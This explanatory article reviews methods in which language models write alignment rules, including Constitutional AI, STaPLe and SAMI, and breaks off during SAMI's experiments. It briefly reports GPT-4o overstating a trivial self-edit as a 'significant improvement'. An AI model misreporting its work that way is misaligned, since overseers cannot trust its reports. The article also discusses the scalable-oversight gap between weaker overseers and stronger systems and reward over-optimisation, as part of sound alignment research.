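# Do Model-Written Rules Keep Aligning Language Models as the Models Grow?

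## What model-written rules are and what scaling would mean

A model-written rule is a short statement, written by a language model, of how an AI system should respond. Developers use such rules in training to sort good responses from bad ones with less human labour. This is part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The practice is fairly new and its main demonstration used small models, so researchers don't yet know whether it keeps working as models grow.

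A language model is a program that predicts text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and current models have billions of them. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which yields a base model. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that powers a chat assistant. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model continues a prompt with loosely related text, while a fine-tuned model given the same prompt answers it.

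Good examples are not enough, because most requests have no single right response. Developers therefore also collect comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model learns from many of these comparisons to score any response. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

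Collecting human feedback is the slow part. Manning's textbook chapter *Alignment through principles* reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and calls this a small data set. A team that wants to cover a new subject or correct a fault has to pay for another round of feedback. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs from one dollar to more than ten, while a comparison by a model costs less than a cent.

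Writing down what labellers should look for reduces the number of labels needed. One sentence can replace thousands of labels, and, as *Living constitutions* (2026) points out, people can read it, cite it and argue with it. But writing and maintaining rules also takes labour. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, object that a fixed set requires experts to foresee every nuance and then amend the text by hand as odd cases turn up. The companies with the most experience of writing rules have had the same problem. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaced its list of standalone rules with a long document that explains its reasons, because models apply narrow rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. It kept fixed prohibitions for a few high-stakes behaviours. In October 2026 OpenAI's *An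 updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* regrouped that company's guidance under five values, also so that models could use judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most of the style rules had been removed.

Both companies still have people write the text. Model-written rules address the same difficulty by having a model draft the rules instead, as many and as specific as the cases require.

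### Constitutional AI

The later methods developed from *Constitutional AI*, in which people wrote all the rules. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful responses. They started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would assist with nearly anything.

The procedure has two stages. In the first, the model receives a prompt designed to draw out bad behaviour. Asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. A second instruction asks it to identify what is harmful or illegal in that response, and the model writes that the hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly a crime. A third instruction asks for a rewrite, and the revised response advises against the hacking. Each pair of critique and revision instructions expresses one rule. Bai and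 colleagues wrote 16 of these rules and drew one at random for each round of critique and revision. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. Then they fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, mixed with helpful responses so that it would stay useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the first drafts.

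The second stage follows RLHF, except that a model compares the responses instead of people. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to a harmful prompt. Another model, usually a base model, received the conversation, both responses and a rule from a second set of 16, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. It had to answer A or B. Bai and colleagues took the probability the model assigned to each letter and used P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) as the label, so less confident choices counted for less. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to get high scores from it.

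Bai and colleagues named this second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In the notation of a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it replaces P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x, with a model's probability, P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x). How well this works depends on how closely P_AI matches P_human and on how the errors affect reinforcement learning. According to the review, AI feedback can equal human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at far lower cost, though it has many of the same problems.

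People still wrote the rules, in what Bai and colleagues call a fairly ad hoc way, and the worked examples that showed the model the format of a critique. They also supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, which were used to train the same reward model as the 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. When the trained assistant scolded its users, the researchers reworded some of the rules.

### Who does what

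"Self-improvement" is a loose term in this literature. Bai and colleagues, for example, applied it to a method with human-written rules. It helps to identify four parts of any such method: the writer of the rules, the target model that trains to follow them, the judge of the responses, and the outside signal, which is the information that reaches training from outside the target model.

Different models can write different rules from the same data. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a model infers rules that would explain people's choices between responses. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares the rules that two models inferred from one data set. Both sets predicted unseen choices almost equally well, but DeepSeek v3.1 wrote mostly about showing understanding and attending to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly about inviting the user to elaborate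 and avoiding repetition. The researchers picked this pair because its accuracies matched, so the example doesn't show how often models' rules diverge. It does show that different sets of rules can predict people's choices about equally well. A target model would receive different instructions depending on which model wrote the rules, and comparing accuracy scores wouldn't reveal the difference.

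Judges are used both in training and in the test afterwards. The usual test result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's; 50% means no difference. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports win rates for summarisation, with human annotators as the test judges. When a much larger model did the judging in training, the annotators preferred the target's summaries to those of the starting model, which had only been fine-tuned, 71% of the time. When the training judge was the same size as the target, the figure was 68%, so in this case a judge no larger than the target worked almost as well. The paper does not count this as strict self-improvement, because the judge and target had been fine-tuned differently. A win rate also depends on who or what does the judging. Many later studies use a model instead of people, and Lambert notes that models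 tend to favour their own output.

For example, suppose a user asks the target model what to write to a landlord who has kept the user's deposit. The model's first draft is long, angry and vague about the amount.

Suppose one model does every step of improving a tenant's letter asking for a deposit back. It writes a rule ("name the amount and set a date for payment"), rewrites the letter to follow it, judges the new version better, and trains on it. This may well help, since models often recognise faults in what they have just written. But if the model hasn't learned that the law gives landlords a fixed period to return deposits, it will leave this out of both the rule and the rewrite, and will have no basis for marking the letter down when it judges it.

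If the model also has a reference answer, here a housing adviser's letter that somebody has marked as good, it can compare its draft with the letter, identify the legal deadline there, and write a rule about citing deadlines. Ramji and colleagues work in roughly this way with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The target model writes its own rules, and the method keeps a rewrite only if it is closer to the reference than the draft was. The rules are therefore self-written, but the reference still provides a rather informative outside signal.

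Several models can also share the roles. A stronger model reads the draft and writes the rule, the target follows it, and a third model picks the better letter. The target may improve just as much, but nobody can tell whether it could have found the rule by itself, because the rule may have come from the stronger model's knowledge of tenancy law.

| | Writer | Target model | Judge in training | Outside signal |
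|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | People | Models of up to 52 billion parameters | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Human-written rules, worked examples, helpfulness labels |
| Ramji and colleagues | The target model | Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | A measure of similarity to the reference answer | Reference answers |
| Anthropic in 2026 | People, with comments from earlier Claude models | Future Claude models | Claude ranks possible responses | The human-written constitution |

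### Three meanings of "scale"

Scaling a method can refer to the size of the target model, the number of iterations, or the gap between the model's ability and that of its overseers.

Size is the easiest kind of scaling to state. Going from 7 or 8 billion parameters to 70 billion is a nine- or tenfold increase. Larger models tend to be better at each of the jobs above, and Bai and colleagues found that they identify harms more accurately, but parameter count is only a loose guide to ability. In *Lecture 7* of his course on these methods, Lambert argues that AI-generated data worked in this kind of training only once models of GPT-4's class had arrived, and he lists Llama 2 among the models that were too unreliable. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters, so a success at that size means little unless the model is named. If there is such a threshold in ability, a failure in a small model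 is also weaker evidence against a method than it seems, because the same method might work in a more capable model.

An iteration is one round of generating data with the current model and training on it. More rounds take computing time but don't necessarily require new labels, which is why hopes of open-ended self-improvement depend on them. Ramji and colleagues saw gains for several rounds before progress levelled off. Bai and colleagues found diminishing returns within a single round, where the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones added little. They also found that too much reinforcement learning made the assistant worse. It became harsh, and it began telling people who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A reward model's score only approximates what people want, and training long enough to raise that score produces responses that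 score well but that people don't want.

Scalable oversight addresses this gap in ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the challenge of overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a given task requires. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, emphasizes making a limited amount of human oversight go far enough. Constitutional AI was a response to both problems. The hope was that AI supervisors could oversee very able systems, but only if the supervisor's ability rises in proportion to the system's and the supervisor stays aligned with people's goals.

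That condition is hard to meet. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They found that success depends on the gap in capability between the two and declines as the system gets stronger. More hopefully, the gap does not depend only on what each party can do alone. Bowman and colleagues chose tasks that specialists can do but that defeated both unaided laypeople and the models of the time. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or they themselves had done without it. Four years after that study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier lab (one of the companies that train the most capable models) using scalable oversight protocols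 in production.

Success in one of these senses implies success in another only with extra assumptions. A 70-billion-parameter model that improves after one round on its own rules may not keep improving. By the fifth round, it would be writing rules after four rounds of its own influence, and any quirks in the early rules could have compounded. A small model that improves for three rounds and then stops may be too small to think of better rules, or it may have learned everything there was to learn from the reference answers. A larger model would help in the first case but might not in the second.

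Model size and the gap between a model and its overseer can also vary independently. Longer training or better data can widen the gap by making a model more able without adding parameters. A change of task can widen it too, since even a model of modest size is beyond an overseer who can't read the programming language it is using. A model can also grow without outgrowing its overseer. Most adults can tell whether a letter to a landlord is any good, whether the model that wrote it has 8 billion parameters or 70 billion. And when a stronger model writes the rules for a 70-billion-parameter target, the overseer is still ahead even though the target has grown. Such a run can succeed completely without addressing the problem that Bowman and colleagues describe.

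## Self-written rules at 7 to 8 billion parameters

The main evidence that a model can write useful rules for itself comes from Self-Taught Principle Learning (STaPLe), a method that Ramji and colleagues at IBM Research presented at NeurIPS 2025. They call the rules "principles". They tried the method on three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B (Meta), Granite-3.1-8B (IBM) and Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba). All three improved over the first few iterations, and then two stalled. No stronger model wrote any of the rules, but each model was given a good answer to work from when it wrote them, so it is hard to say how much it would have improved without that help.

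### The loop

Each training example pairs a prompt with a reference answer. The model first responds to the prompt without seeing the reference. A program then measures how much the response overlaps with the reference using Rouge-L, a score based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. The score ranges from 0 to 1. A response that scores at least 0.4 counts as good enough, and the loop moves on to the next prompt.

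If the score is lower, the model receives the prompt, its own response and the reference, and is asked to name a high-level rule that would improve the response for a human reader and bring it closer to the reference. It does this 16 times, with enough randomness that the rules differ. For each rule, it writes a critique of the first response and then a revision based on the critique. The model can't see the reference during these two steps, so it can't simply copy it. The program scores the 16 revisions and keeps the highest-scoring one only if it is closer to the reference than the first response was. Otherwise, the prompt isn't used for training.

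Each success yields a chain of the prompt, the first response, the rule and the revision, without the critique. Fine-tuning on these chains teaches the model to answer, state a rule and revise its answer without being told to. The benchmarks score only the revision. The next iteration repeats the procedure with the fine-tuned model and new prompts.

In the tenant's letter example, with invented scores, the model's angry first draft scores 0.22 against the housing adviser's letter. The model then proposes 16 rules, including one to use a calmer tone and one to state the legal deadline. The revision for the deadline rule scores 0.31, and the one for the tone rule scores 0.25. Several others score below 0.22 because the model has reworded sentences that happened to match the adviser's. The deadline revision has the best score and beats the first draft, so the program adds the chain with that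 rule to the training set and discards the other 15 attempts.

That chain took 49 generations: one first response, 16 rules, 16 critiques and 16 revisions. A chain with N rules takes 3N + 1 generations. The first iteration used 50,000 prompts, so it took up to 2.45 million generations for each model, though a prompt needs only one generation if the first response passes the threshold. Llama's first iteration produced about 28,200 chains, so it took at most 87 generations per chain on average. Fine-tuning takes little compute by comparison, with three passes over the chains.

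### The mathematics

Ramji and colleagues derive the loop from a statistical model in which the rule is a latent variable, meaning something that nobody observed but that would explain what they did observe. The data contain a reference answer but no record of what makes it better than the model's attempt. The rule is a guess at the reason. Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the first response, z for the rule, y₂ for the revision and y_G for the reference. Training tries to maximise the probability of ending up at the reference:

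p(y_G | x, y₁) = Σ_{y₂} Σ_z p(y_G | x, y₁, z, y₂) · p(y₂, z | x, y₁; θ)

The last factor is the probability that the language model, with parameters θ, writes this rule and this revision. The factor before it, the validator, is a fixed formula that measures how well the revision matches the reference. The sums run over every possible rule and revision, which is too many to compute, so the method relies on samples.

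The general technique is expectation-maximization. It alternates between estimating the hidden variable with the current parameters and adjusting the parameters to make those estimates more probable. Here the first step consists of finding rules and revisions that lead towards the reference, and the second is the fine-tuning. The samples come from the distribution

p̃(y₂, z | x, y₁, y_G) = p(z | x, y₁, y_G) · p(y₂ | x, y₁, z)

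in which y_G appears only where the model writes the rule. A rule could still carry the reference's text into the revision, for instance by quoting it. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that the request for a high-level rule makes it unlikely in practice.

With f for the Rouge-L score, the validator gives each revision a weight proportional to its gain:

f(y₂, y_G) − f(y₁, y_G) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

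In theory, the method then accepts a revision with a probability equal to its gain divided by the largest possible gain. If the largest possible gain were 0.09, the method would always accept the deadline version of the tenant's letter and would accept the calmer version, with its gain of 0.03, a third of the time. The simpler published algorithm keeps only the best of the 16 and weights every kept chain equally, so a gain of 0.01 counts as much as a gain of 0.09.

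Ramji and colleagues also show that the update amounts to a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the gain in similarity to the reference over the first response. The training therefore keeps a rule if it happened to bring the response closer to the reference.

### From thousands of rules to a few dozen

Each iteration yields thousands of distinct rules, far too many for a person to read. A variant of the method compresses them. A small separate model converts each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm starts with every rule on its own and keeps merging the nearest groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a set distance. Each cluster C_k then gets one representative, the medoid, which is the member with the smallest total distance to the rest:

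m_k = argmin_{i ∈ C_k} Σ_{j ∈ C_k} ‖e_i − e_j‖

where e_i is the embedding of rule i. The medoid replaces the original rule in every chain that belongs to the cluster, and the list of medoids is the constitution. The published constitutions contain 29 rules for Llama, 35 for Granite and 49 for Qwen, and by iteration 4 they had shrunk to roughly half their first size. People had some influence here. The researchers looked through the clusters and set the distance by hand, making sure that at least 30 remained in each of the first three iterations. An automatic search for the distance, which they tried later, gave almost the same benchmark scores.

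Clustering changes only the label in the chain and keeps the revision, which the model wrote for a different and usually more specific rule. For example, a revision that added a legal deadline might end up under "Specificity and Completeness". Clustering hardly affected the results. In iteration 3, Llama won 35.7% of comparisons on a standard benchmark with clustering and 35.6% without it. Apparently the exact wording of a rule matters little for the gains, which fits the finding in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that quite different rules can predict people's choices equally well. That paper recommends treating a constitution as a product of the model that inferred it, not as an explanation of the preferences.

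### Results over four iterations

The prompts came in equal parts from four public data sets: conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, the general instructions in UltraFeedback, Reddit posts with summaries, and questions about Wikipedia articles. Where a data set recorded which response people or raters preferred, that response served as the reference. The first iteration used 50,000 prompts, and each later iteration used 10,000 new ones.

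Ramji and colleagues tested the models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 prompts, each with a follow-up question, and GPT-4o scores the responses from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and measures a model's win rate against GPT-4's responses, corrected for length. IFEval has 541 prompts with explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The table gives their results for the version without clustering. The share of prompts that yielded a chain is calculated from the number of chains they report.

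| | Before training | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| MT-Bench score | 7.46 | 7.66 | 7.74 | 7.74 | 7.71 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 26.9% | 32.2% | 34.4% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| IFEval win rate over the original model | – | 65.6% | 66.2% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| IFEval win rate over the previous iteration | – | 65.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 49.4% |
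| Prompts that yielded a chain | – | 56% | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| **Granite-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| MT-Bench score | 7.83 | 7.99 | 8.04 | 8.06 | 8.04 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.2% | 36.7% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 38.4% |
| IFEval win rate over the original model | – | 65.1% | 65.2% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| IFEval win rate over the previous iteration | – | 65.1% | 62.3% | 58.0% | 47.9% |
| Prompts that yielded a chain | – | 48% | 52% | 59% | 63% |
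| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | |
| MT-Bench score | 6.83 | 7.03 | 7.14 | 7.20 | 7.24 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.4% | 37.3% | 39.4% | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval win rate over the original model | – | 68.2% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| IFEval win rate over the previous iteration | – | 68.2% | 61.2% | 63.4% | 60.8% |
| Prompts that yielded a chain | – | 62% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

At their best, the models gained between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval, and about two-thirds of that gain came in the first iteration. The MT-Bench gains came mostly from the follow-up questions. Llama's score on these rose from 6.83 to 7.31 by iteration 3, while its score on the opening questions rose only from 8.09 to 8.16.

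The IFEval figures look the most impressive but are the weakest evidence, because the comparison behind them favoured the fine-tuned model. A judge model, Prometheus, compared that model's response with the original model's and picked the one that better followed the rule the fine-tuned model had just named. If the rule was directness, the judge picked the more direct response. The original model had written its response without aiming at any such rule. The figures also don't measure whether a response obeyed the instructions in the prompt.

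In one published example, the prompt asked for a statement about the European Central Bank in the manner of a US president, without alarmism about inflation, and with the words "ink" and "memoirs" in it. Granite's first response left out both words. Granite then named the rule "Urgency and Action Steps" and rewrote the statement. The rewrite improves on the first response by including both words, but it also calls the subject "a matter of utmost urgency", which fits poorly with the request to avoid alarmism. A judge that looks for urgency will reward that phrase and ignore the added words. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench measure general quality, so the smaller gains on them deserve more trust.

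Those gains do not appear to come simply from imitating the reference answers. When Ramji and colleagues fine-tuned the same models directly on the references from the first 50,000 prompts, AlpacaEval win rates fell slightly for all three, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. Self-Refine, in which the original model criticises and revises its own response without any rule, did little better. It lowered Llama's win rate by 0.8 points and raised Granite's by 1.5 and Qwen's by 0.3.

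A closer comparison, which the researchers call STaR after an earlier method, fine-tunes on revisions from the same loop but leaves the rule out of the training text. By iteration 4, STaR had gained 4.9 points on AlpacaEval for Llama, 5.4 for Granite and 7.4 for Qwen, while STaPLe had gained 6.5, 8.2 and 9.8. Teaching the model to state a rule before revising therefore helped, but the models made most of the gain without it. At iteration 3, when Llama and Granite did best, STaR had a little over half of STaPLe's gain for those two models.

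Rules produced every revision that STaR trained on, so it does not test the same loop without rules. The experiments include no run in which the model revised its response 16 times without a rule and the program kept the best attempt. This is a serious gap, because the best of 16 revisions is likely to beat the first response by chance. If the revisions were just fresh attempts at the prompt, no closer to the reference on average than the first response, each of the 17 texts would be equally likely to score highest, and one of the revisions would beat the first response in 16 cases out of 17. A kept chain is therefore poor evidence that its rule helped, and fine-tuning on lucky attempts might also improve a model.

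### Why two of the models stalled

In iteration 4, Prometheus preferred Llama's new responses to those of the previous iteration 49.4% of the time, and Granite's 47.9% of the time. Chance could explain either difference from 50%, so on this measure it is safer to say that the two models stopped improving than that they got worse. Their AlpacaEval scores also fell, by 2.2 points for Llama and 1.4 for Granite. Qwen was still improving, with Prometheus preferring its new responses 60.8% of the time.

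One possible reason is that the models ran out of new rules. The share of chains with a rule the model hadn't used before fell with each iteration. But Qwen, the one model that kept improving, found fewer new rules in the later iterations than the other two.

The models also did not run out of training examples. The share of prompts that yielded a chain rose in every iteration for every model, from 56% to 66% for Llama and from 48% to 63% for Granite. Judging by this filter alone, the fourth iteration was the most successful. So similarity to the reference no longer tracked quality as rated by a judge, much as happens when training pushes a reward model's score too far. The share could also have risen because the first responses got worse and so were easier to beat.

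The rules may be part of the reason scores fell in iteration 4. With clustering, Llama lost 0.8 points on AlpacaEval in that iteration instead of 2.2, and Granite lost 0.6 instead of 1.4. The STaR version, which had no rules in its training text, didn't fall. Perhaps training on thousands of narrow rules makes a model's corrections too specific, and clustering the rules into a few dozen limits the damage. The differences are small, though, and the STaR version was still well below STaPLe's best scores, so it may have had more room to improve.

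Room for improvement might also explain Qwen's results. It had the lowest MT-Bench score at the start, and after four iterations it was still below Llama's starting score. On AlpacaEval, however, it started level with Granite. Results from three models of nearly the same size can't settle this or show whether a larger model would stall later.

Ramji and colleagues suggest using the win rate over the previous iteration to decide when to stop. That is sensible, but it requires an outside judge, and without one the loop would have continued. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions without feedback on whether a revision had improved its behaviour. About 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. GPT-4o described one edit as a "significant improvement" when it had mostly swapped adjectives and section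 labels. STaPLe at least requires each revision to move towards a text from outside the model.

### What the reference answers contributed

The method uses the reference twice. The model reads it as a hint when writing a rule, and the program uses it as a filter when choosing among the revisions. Ramji and colleagues are right that the method needs no human supervision beyond the labels in public data sets. It also meets the definition in a survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), which requires that a model improve "without continuous human-in-the-loop supervision", because people had finished their part before training began. But that definition doesn't account for how much information people supplied beforehand.

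Testing this would require running the loop again without the reference, or with a wrong one, and the STaPLe experiments don't include such a run. They do include one in which Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored the responses in place of Rouge-L, which raised the number of generations per prompt to 4N + 2, or 66. After three iterations, the AlpacaEval results were within about a point of the originals, with Granite slightly better and the others slightly worse, so the choice of similarity measure isn't critical. But Phi-4 was still comparing each response with the same references, so this run doesn't show what would happen without them.

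#### The filter

Work on other methods suggests that the filter alone provides a lot of information about which responses people prefer. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how often simple measures picked the response that users of the Chatbot Arena website had voted for, using about 900 pairs of responses. Always choosing the longer response matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, matched it more than 72% of the time with a single reference from a strong model, and 74.2% with five references. Rouge-L performed about as well as BLEU. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data reached 76.7%.

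Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning, without any rules. Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with the reward model. Fine-tuning on the references gave 40.0. However, these runs started from the base version of Qwen, which had much more to learn than the instruction-tuned version used in STaPLe. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 29.1 to 32.2, a smaller gain than from fine-tuning. Still, the results show that a model can improve a good deal just by being pushed towards reference answers. STaPLe's filter also pushes the model towards reference answers, and some of its gains probably come from this.

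In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report results that are more encouraging for self-improvement. They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on reference answers by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Each model then generated five responses per prompt and was trained to prefer the best to the worst. The table shows how the AlpacaEval win rate depended on what chose the best and worst responses.

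| Shi and colleagues: AlpacaEval win rate | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 14.4% |
| After fine-tuning on references | 53.9% | 48.8% |
| Then choosing by word overlap with the reference | 56.4% | 50.9% |
| Then choosing by the model itself, without the reference | 67.5% | 65.1% |
| Then choosing by the model itself, with the reference | 73.1% | 70.0% |

The model's own judgment worked far better than word overlap, and adding the reference raised the score by about five points. The gap between overlap and the model's unaided judgment was much smaller on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. Llama scored 52.1 there with overlap and 53.8 with its own judgment, compared with 42.2 after fine-tuning alone. If small models are such useful judges of their own responses, STaPLe may be underusing them, because it has them write the rules but never choose the winning response.

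DeepSeek-V3 influenced even the choices made without a reference, because the model making them had already trained on its answers. Shi and colleagues call their setting "semi-self-improvement", a term that also fits STaPLe. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to imitate DeepSeek-V3 doubled its win rate, while fine-tuning on the references in STaPLe's data sets gained nothing. As whole answers, STaPLe's references were evidently no better than what its models could already write, and they were useful only for showing in which direction to revise.

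#### The hint

The hint is harder to assess. The closest evidence comes from studies of on-policy self-distillation in mathematics. In this technique, a model attempts a problem, and a frozen copy of the model that is given the worked solution computes probabilities for each next word in the attempt. The model is then trained to match those probabilities. The solution serves only as a hint, because no filter compares the result with it.

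The correct solution matters surprisingly little in this setting. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the frozen copy saw the correct solution, and to 67.6% when it saw the solution to a different problem. They also tried switching the frozen copy to reasoning mode, in which Qwen3 models normally think at length before they answer. The copy still only gave probabilities for the next words of the attempt, and accuracy was almost the same whether the copy had a solution (59.4%) or not (60.3%). They found that the model's predictions had moved more towards its own existing behaviour in reasoning mode than towards anything specific to the solution.

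Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, ran a similar comparison on smaller models and found smaller effects. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points with no solution, 1.7 with the answer to another problem, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no solution was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing six kinds of hint. With SmolLM3-3B, a complete record of the reasoning added two points halfway through training, but by the end the model was worse than at the start in every condition.

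The same could easily be true of STaPLe, although none of this involved written rules, and most of STaPLe's prompts don't have right answers the way mathematics does. Many of its rules are as general as "Conciseness and Clarity", which a model could propose for almost any response without reading the reference. If so, the models rely less on the hint to write the rules than its presence suggests, and the rules contain less information about the particular prompt than the method's mathematics assumes. Showing the model a reference from a different prompt, while keeping the correct one in the filter, would test this with no extra compute.

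#### When the model is as good as its references

The filter relies on the assumption that revisions closer to the reference are better, which becomes less safe as models improve. A revision that is better than the reference but worded differently scores lower than one that copies its phrasing. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, references from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters matched users' votes 60.9% of the time, which is worse than always picking the longer response.

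Larger models may also benefit less from references. Shi and colleagues measured how often various models agreed with human annotators about which of two responses was better, with and without a reference written by GPT-4o. The reference raised agreement from 71.8% to 79.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. A model of that size might not need the reference answers that STaPLe depends on. Just as possibly, it might gain very little from STaPLe, because the main source of new information would be answers it could have written itself.

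## Model-written rules from 7 to 70 billion parameters

In the best-known run at 70 billion parameters, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford University trained Llama 3 70B to follow rules about summarising Reddit posts (*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, 2024). GPT-4 judged that the trained model followed the rules better than the original in 60% to 68% of comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that a large model can get better at following rules without human labels or reference answers. The run doesn't show that a large model can write rules for itself, because Claude Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, wrote them all.

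### Making a response reveal its constitution

The method, SAMI, is based on the guess that base models already connect an instruction such as "be concise" with concise writing, at least weakly, because they were trained on a great deal of text. SAMI is meant to strengthen that connection.

A writer model receives the names of two qualities, such as concise and comprehensive. For each quality, it writes a rule and the rule's opposite. The opposite of the rule for concise, for instance, is that summaries should be lengthy. Choosing either the rule or its opposite for each quality gives four possible constitutions. The target model then answers the same prompt under two different constitutions, and training makes each response more likely under the constitution that produced it and less likely under the other. Ideally, someone who saw only the prompt and the response could tell which constitution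 the model had received.

SAMI trains a model to follow whatever rules it receives, while STaPLe trains a model to come up with its own. With SAMI, the constitution stays in the prompt after training, and people still have to choose it. The model learns to follow bad rules too. If a constitution asks for a vague and incomplete summary, that is the correct response. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could train models to follow harmful rules, and they kept the responses to potentially harmful requests out of their public repository.

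### The objective

Mutual information measures how much one learns about one thing by observing another. SAMI tries to increase I(Y; C | X), the information that the response Y gives about the constitution C when the prompt X is known. Nobody can compute this exactly, because it involves every possible response, so the method raises an estimate that serves as a lower bound. For a prompt x, constitutions c₁ to c_N, and the response y_j that the model wrote under c_j, the estimate is

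(1/2N) Σ_j [ log( π(y_j | x, c_j) / (1/N) Σ_k π(y_k | x, c_j) ) + log( π(y_j | x, c_j) / (1/N) Σ_k π(y_j | x, c_k) ) ]

where π is the probability that the target model assigns to a response. The first logarithm compares different responses under one constitution, and the second compares one response under different constitutions. The first is a valid bound only if the responses are equally likely overall. Fränken and colleagues assume this, though it is doubtful when one constitution asks for short texts and another for long ones.

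Suppose the tenant from the earlier example posts on Reddit about the missing deposit, and the model summarises the post once under each of two constitutions. The probabilities below are invented, and real ones would be far smaller, but only the ratios matter.

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution: be brief | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Constitution: be lengthy | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The model wrote the short summary under the first constitution and the long one under the second, so training should raise 0.04 and 0.03 relative to the other two entries. The 0.04 entry is 1.6 times its row average and 1.33 times its column average. The 0.03 entry is 1.2 times its row average and 1.5 times its column average. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these four ratios, which is 0.34. If the constitution made no difference and all four entries were equal, the score would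 be 0. If training changed the table to 0.05 on the diagonal and 0.005 elsewhere, the score would rise to 0.60.

*ENIGMA* (2025), which adapts the method, points out that the score can't exceed log N, where N is the number of constitutions compared at once. Comparing more constitutions would raise this limit, but it requires N² probabilities for every prompt. In *ENIGMA*, a simple version of this made each training step about ten times slower than reinforcement learning alone, though a more efficient version removed nearly all of the slowdown. Fränken and colleagues compared two constitutions at a time, which limits the score to 0.69. A model can therefore reach the maximum by making its two responses easy to tell apart, even if it follows neither constitution very well.

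### Mistral 7B on dialogue

The first experiment trained the base version of Mistral 7B on requests from Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, which STaPLe also uses. Claude Opus wrote the rules, and the researchers shortened them by hand. They also removed responses that began with "I'm sorry" from the training data so that the model wouldn't learn to be evasive. For 250 helpful and 250 harmful requests, GPT-4 then chose the response that better followed a constitution requiring both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses, so the win rates include a correction for length.

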